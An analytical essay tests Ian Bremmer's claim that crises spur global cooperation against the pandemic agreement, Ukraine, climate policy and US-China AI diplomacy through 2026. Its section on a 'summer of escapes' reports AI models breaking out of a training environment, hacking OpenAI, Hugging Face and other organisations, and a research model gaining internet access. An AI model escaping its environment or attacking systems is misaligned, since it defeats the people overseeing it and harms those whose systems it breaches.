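In 2022 Bremmer wrote that COVID-19 had not been frightening enough to make countries build a new system of global public health cooperation. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, adopted part of such a system, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls the first of its kind and legally binding. China supported the agreement, but the United States took no part. Trump had ordered a second US withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026.

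The agreement is not yet in force, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex. Under the terms described in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026), countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fast and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Without such a deal, a poor country might share a virus sample only for richer countries to buy up the vaccine. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027.

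*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a week of talks in September brought countries closer but ended without consensus. They were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, what a government must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, after two more weeks of talks, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said there had been considerable progress on both halves of the bargain (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

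This is a better result than Bremmer expected, but it doesn't fit his theory well. Governments decided to negotiate in December 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, so fear may have prompted the talks. But they adopted the text when most people had stopped thinking about COVID-19, and by then it was mostly the work of patient diplomats. The loss of fear may still do damage. Slaughter said in 2022 that the urgency was already fading, and Walt expected governments to neglect their preparations after five or ten quiet years.

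Riaz's complaint about Bremmer's Western perspective is relevant here too. In his essay, Bremmer acknowledges that developing countries mostly got "the short end of the stick" in the pandemic, but presents them as victims of other countries' decisions. In the annex talks, they have something the rich countries need and are bargaining over what they will get in return.

### Ukraine: Europe held together, Washington did not

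Bremmer's claims about Europe have held up well. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Germany changed its constitution in March 2025 to allow more borrowing for defence. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and less than 20 percent in 2024. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion.

American unity on Ukraine did not last. Bremmer had emphasized the nearly unanimous House vote against Russia in March 2022. Two years later, House Republicans held up military aid to Ukraine for months, and when it passed, more of them voted against it than for it. In February 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a UN resolution on the war that Ukraine and its European allies had put forward. The next month, it cut off weapons and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week.

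Bremmer anticipated some of this, warning in the essay that Trump might return and that a long stalemate might change the mood in Europe. But he also argued that the war strengthened people's will to respond because it kept confirming what they already believed, whereas among many Republicans it weakened that will.

He misjudged two other governments in the same essay. He thought the invasion had forced Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, to curb his enthusiasm for Putin, but Orbán went on to obstruct EU aid to Ukraine and visited Putin in Moscow in July 2024. He also wrote that China had offered Russia friendship but no military support and little money. China has since bought huge amounts of Russian oil and sold Russia many of the machine tools and electronics its arms factories need.

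Walt and Slaughter were more cautious in the podcast, about two months into the war. Slaughter gave the West an A for its response so far, but both asked how the West wanted the war to end. Walt said that American and Ukrainian interests would never fully match. Slaughter listed the countries that had abstained when the United States moved to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, including India, Brazil, South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia and Pakistan. Russia's invasion frightened its neighbours and their allies, but much of the world did not see it as a common danger.

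Europe's actions in 2025 may be the best support for Bremmer's theory. Once European governments feared they could no longer count on Washington, they found money and changed rules that had seemed fixed for years. He expects fear to prompt this kind of action, though here it did so within one group of friendly countries.

### Climate: progress without consensus

Bremmer was more hopeful about climate change than about the other crises, and in September 2022 he said that humanity was "preparing to actually beat climate change". His claim that climate "fake news" was over was too optimistic in 2022 and is wrong now. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the country to withdraw from the 1992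 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests and from the IPCC, which Bremmer uses as his model for agreeing on facts.

Clean energy kept growing anyway. In the first half of 2025, the world got more electricity from renewables than from coal for the first time, and investors were putting about twice as much into clean energy as into fossil fuels. China was installing more than half the world's new solar capacity.

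This supports Bremmer's forecast better than his explanation for it. If the American government can reject the science while building continues, then low prices now seem to matter more than agreement. Agreement may have mattered more early on, since solar panels became cheap partly because governments that worried about the climate subsidised them when they were expensive. But that would make the IPCC a model for starting something over decades, which is less useful in an emergency.

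It is too early to judge Bremmer's forecast of a shift away from fossil fuels. They still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, because most transport, heating and heavy industry do not yet run on electricity. In 2022 Bremmer expected most energy to come from other sources within one generation, but in May 2023 he told The Hub it would take two.

In the same interview he said that the world would miss the UN's target of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees and that 2.6 degrees was most likely. He said he could argue for two degrees as a technologist, because of what AI might contribute, and for three as a political scientist, because there was "so little coordination at the global level". This is surprising, because he considers climate change the best model of cooperation. He also expected rising seas to wipe out some cities and tens of millions of people to die because governments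 had acted too late, but he still called it a crisis that humanity could handle. By that standard it is hard to see why COVID-19, which killed at least 15 million people, counts as a failure.

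## AI as the test of the argument, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after *The Power of Crisis* came out. When Eurasia Group listed AI among its top risks for 2023, Bremmer called the risk "weapons of mass disruption", a phrase ChatGPT had supplied, according to The National (2023). In February 2023, he told the newspaper that he worried about bots credible enough to bring down a big company and about a huge AI-driven campaign against a new vaccine.

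### From one winner to millions of users

On 16 May 2023 Bremmer discussed the paperback edition with The Hub and named three dangers of AI, including disinformation and job losses. He thought disinformation threatened democracy, because people who cannot tell a bot from a person soon cannot tell what is true, and then stop believing in any authority. He thought job losses were the smallest of the three dangers, but still expected them to cause a revolution if governments did nothing. Trade and robots had displaced workers over decades, which left time to respond, whereas AI would do it within one generation.

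Bremmer's starkest warning was about proliferation. Even if Microsoft and Google kept their own systems safe, he said, almost everyone would soon have tools nearly as good. Some would be malicious, and others would be "curious tinkerers" who did harm by mistake. He compared this to millions of people having nuclear weapons and called it "an actual existential risk", a description he had refused to apply to COVID-19 a few minutes earlier.

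This is close to the opposite of what he feared in the book, where AI's greatest risk was that one country would gain an insurmountable lead. Washington and Beijing could negotiate over such a lead, but an agreement between them would restrain millions of users only if it also controlled what companies released. ChatGPT did not cause the whole change, since Bremmer had already told Jordan Harbinger in 2022 that widely available weapons worried him more than quantum computing. By May 2023 he ranked quantum computing even lower among his concerns, because it was further off and people were preparing for it.

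The nuclear comparison exaggerates the danger in some areas. A warhead is useful only for destruction or threats, but a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owner as well as an attacker. The comparison works better for biology, because someone can release a virus long before anyone can make a vaccine against it. Bremmer said that about a hundred people had the expertise and technology to create a new smallpox virus, and that their number was "exploding".

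His claim is also awkward for his thesis, because he said "you cannot handle" proliferation on this scale. If so, AI could bring about cooperation only as nuclear weapons had, through fear of a catastrophe that had not happened yet. He said "There's no pause button" and dismissed Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause as a trick by someone who was behind. He still proposed the expert panel of 2022, now placed within the UN, although this was a slow remedy and he thought the danger was coming very fast.

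In August 2023 Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, partly filled this gap in "The AI Power Paradox", an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They kept the scientific panel and added two bodies. In one, the United States and China would work to prevent an AI arms race. The other, a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the board that coordinates the world's financial regulators, would respond when a dangerous system escaped human control. They also wanted the rules to be "impermeable", a much stricter standard than anything Bremmer had proposed in 2022, because one escaped system could do enormous damage. Their joint PBS interview about the essay included the warning that governments could not build the new institutions alone, that trying would be "a road to ruin", and that technology companies would have to govern alongside them.

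### The UN builds a panel

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed Bremmer to a 39-member High-level Advisory Body on AI. People from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sat on it with officials and academics, including two from China, so it somewhat resembled the mixed forum he had been asking for. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and a fund to help poorer countries, but not an agency with enforcement powers.

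Within days, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the panel and the dialogue, and in August 2025 the General Assembly settled the terms without a vote. Bremmer deserves some credit as one of the 39 members of the UN advisory body that recommended them, but the idea of a panel was not his. In 2018, Canada and France had proposed an AI panel modelled on the IPCC.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years and speak only for themselves. Each year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, without prescribing policy, and present the summary to the governments' dialogue. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect laboratories or issue orders. The Assembly also restricted both to non-military uses of AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and most of the other ways Bremmer thought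 technology might start a world war.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. This reversed the order Bremmer had planned for his World Data Organization, because China was inside the UN's arrangement and the United States was objecting to it.

The vote matters because Bremmer's argument from climate change depends on governments agreeing about the facts. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they cannot easily disown them. The AI panel's experts do not need that approval. This should let them work faster and write more bluntly, but governments can ignore findings they dislike.

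Bremmer has continued to defend the UN's role. At a summit in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, he said that whoever wins in AI will largely determine "what society looks like". "That's kind of why you need the UN", he added, according to GZERO Media's *Agentic AI*. In February 2026 he said there was "zero trust" between the United States and China. In June he called for the two governments to talk about AI, and in July he said AI needed oversight beyond any one country. These statements are compatible, since he had always held that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. But they show that he thought little had changed since the book.

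### A summer of escapes

Several AI shocks in 2026 could have been the "first crisis" that Bremmer told Preet Bharara might make the world agree on rules.

In April Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. In a June review, the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them. The episode fits what Bremmer calls a technopolar order, because a private company judged the danger and decided who could use the model to defend against it.

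More incidents followed in July, when a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists these incidents along with others involving Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both the United States and China therefore had evidence from their own laboratories that AI models could cause such incidents.

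The alarm became public in September. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI.

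The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, objects that such percentages look more precise than they are. Nobody has past cases for calculating the odds of extinction, so the figures express how confident someone feels. He still thinks the danger is worth discussing and notes that it was already affecting world politics. A scientific panel on AI faces the same lack of past cases.

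Bremmer spent much of that month trying to redirect the fear. In *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), a video of 14 September, he argued that the risks in the headlines might not be the ones to worry about. Two days later he addressed the doomsday rhetoric in a column, *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026). The summary of his next video, GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), puts his position most clearly: AI probably won't end the world on its own, but it may make it easier for people to trigger a catastrophe they cannot control. On 24 September, at a panel during the UN General Assembly, he again discussed the danger from how people choose to use AI, according to GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026).

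This repeats the proliferation argument of 2023, which may well be right about the largest dangers. It fits the events of July less well, because in the OpenAI case the models broke out on their own, and no terrorist or curious tinkerer was responsible. It also puts Bremmer in an odd position, because fear of AI was having roughly the effect his book had predicted, but it was partly a fear he considered misplaced. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

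### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

Xi arrived in Washington that week, and the two governments agreed to set up the AI safety channel and created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs,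 though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to the same report, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a clear alert threshold, each government can decide whether its own embarrassing accident is serious enough to report.

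Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* that Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the mood was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

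The most substantial result came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". Under the last version, a general would have to order an attack, but a swarm of drones could still choose its own targets once the attack began. This would do more about the danger of a machine starting a war than about the self-firing weapons that Bremmer described in 2022, which it would do little to limit.

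### Fear and its results

On 28 September, two days after Xi went home, Bremmer wrote in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) that the United States and China appeared to be heading toward confrontation on AI instead of cooperation.

The definition of a Goldilocks crisis in Bremmer's book suggests a slightly more favorable reading. The incidents of 2026 were about the right size, because they frightened powerful people in both countries but left governments fully able to act. Some cooperation did follow, including a channel for reporting incidents. The channel addresses what went wrong in July so directly that the incidents probably helped produce it.

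But the escapes of 2026 may not have been necessary for the United States and China to discuss AI. Officials from the two countries had already held talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The fear in the summer of 2026 may mostly have restarted those discussions.

The cooperation also hardly tests Bremmer's claim that fear makes governments accept sacrifices, because neither government gave up anything important in September or November. They could have slowed their most advanced projects or let outsiders inspect them. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all favoured a slower pace. Trump rejected the idea and wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Welch reports that Trump considered his own leadership and regulatory authority enough protection.

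Fear had more effect within countries and companies. By September the Trump administration was reviewing advanced models before their release, under a scheme that Welch calls "voluntary" only in name. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These measures could reduce the danger for everyone, much as one country's solar panels benefit all countries in Bremmer's account of climate change. But they could also lead each government to think it has done enough on its own.

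Some of the fear about AI intensified the rivalry between the US and China. Gunitsky notes that in mid-September China's minister of state security warned that American AI threatened Chinese infrastructure. In November Bessent said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs among the threats to the détente.

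In 2023 Bremmer told The Hub that he understood targeted controls on chips with military uses, but was "deeply concerned" that such measures would go further and erode the American and Chinese economies' dependence on each other, which kept them and the world fairly stable. In a sign that this may be happening, Bessent said China was ordering few of the best American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own.

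Reagan's alien invasion scenario helps explain why a common danger had such divided effects. The aliens would have threatened both superpowers from outside, and neither could have hoped to own them. Dangerous AI, however, comes from companies in the two rival countries, so each government can regard its own models as protection and the other's as the threat. An accident at an American laboratory may therefore make Beijing more afraid of America without making it more afraid of AI.

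Nuclear history gives some reason for patience. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They too began with a modest channel, and Welch argued before the September summit that talks could prepare for more serious coordination later. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to a war that would have destroyed their countries, and nothing in 2026 frightened Trump and Xi as much. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business from Shenzhen is a set of tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
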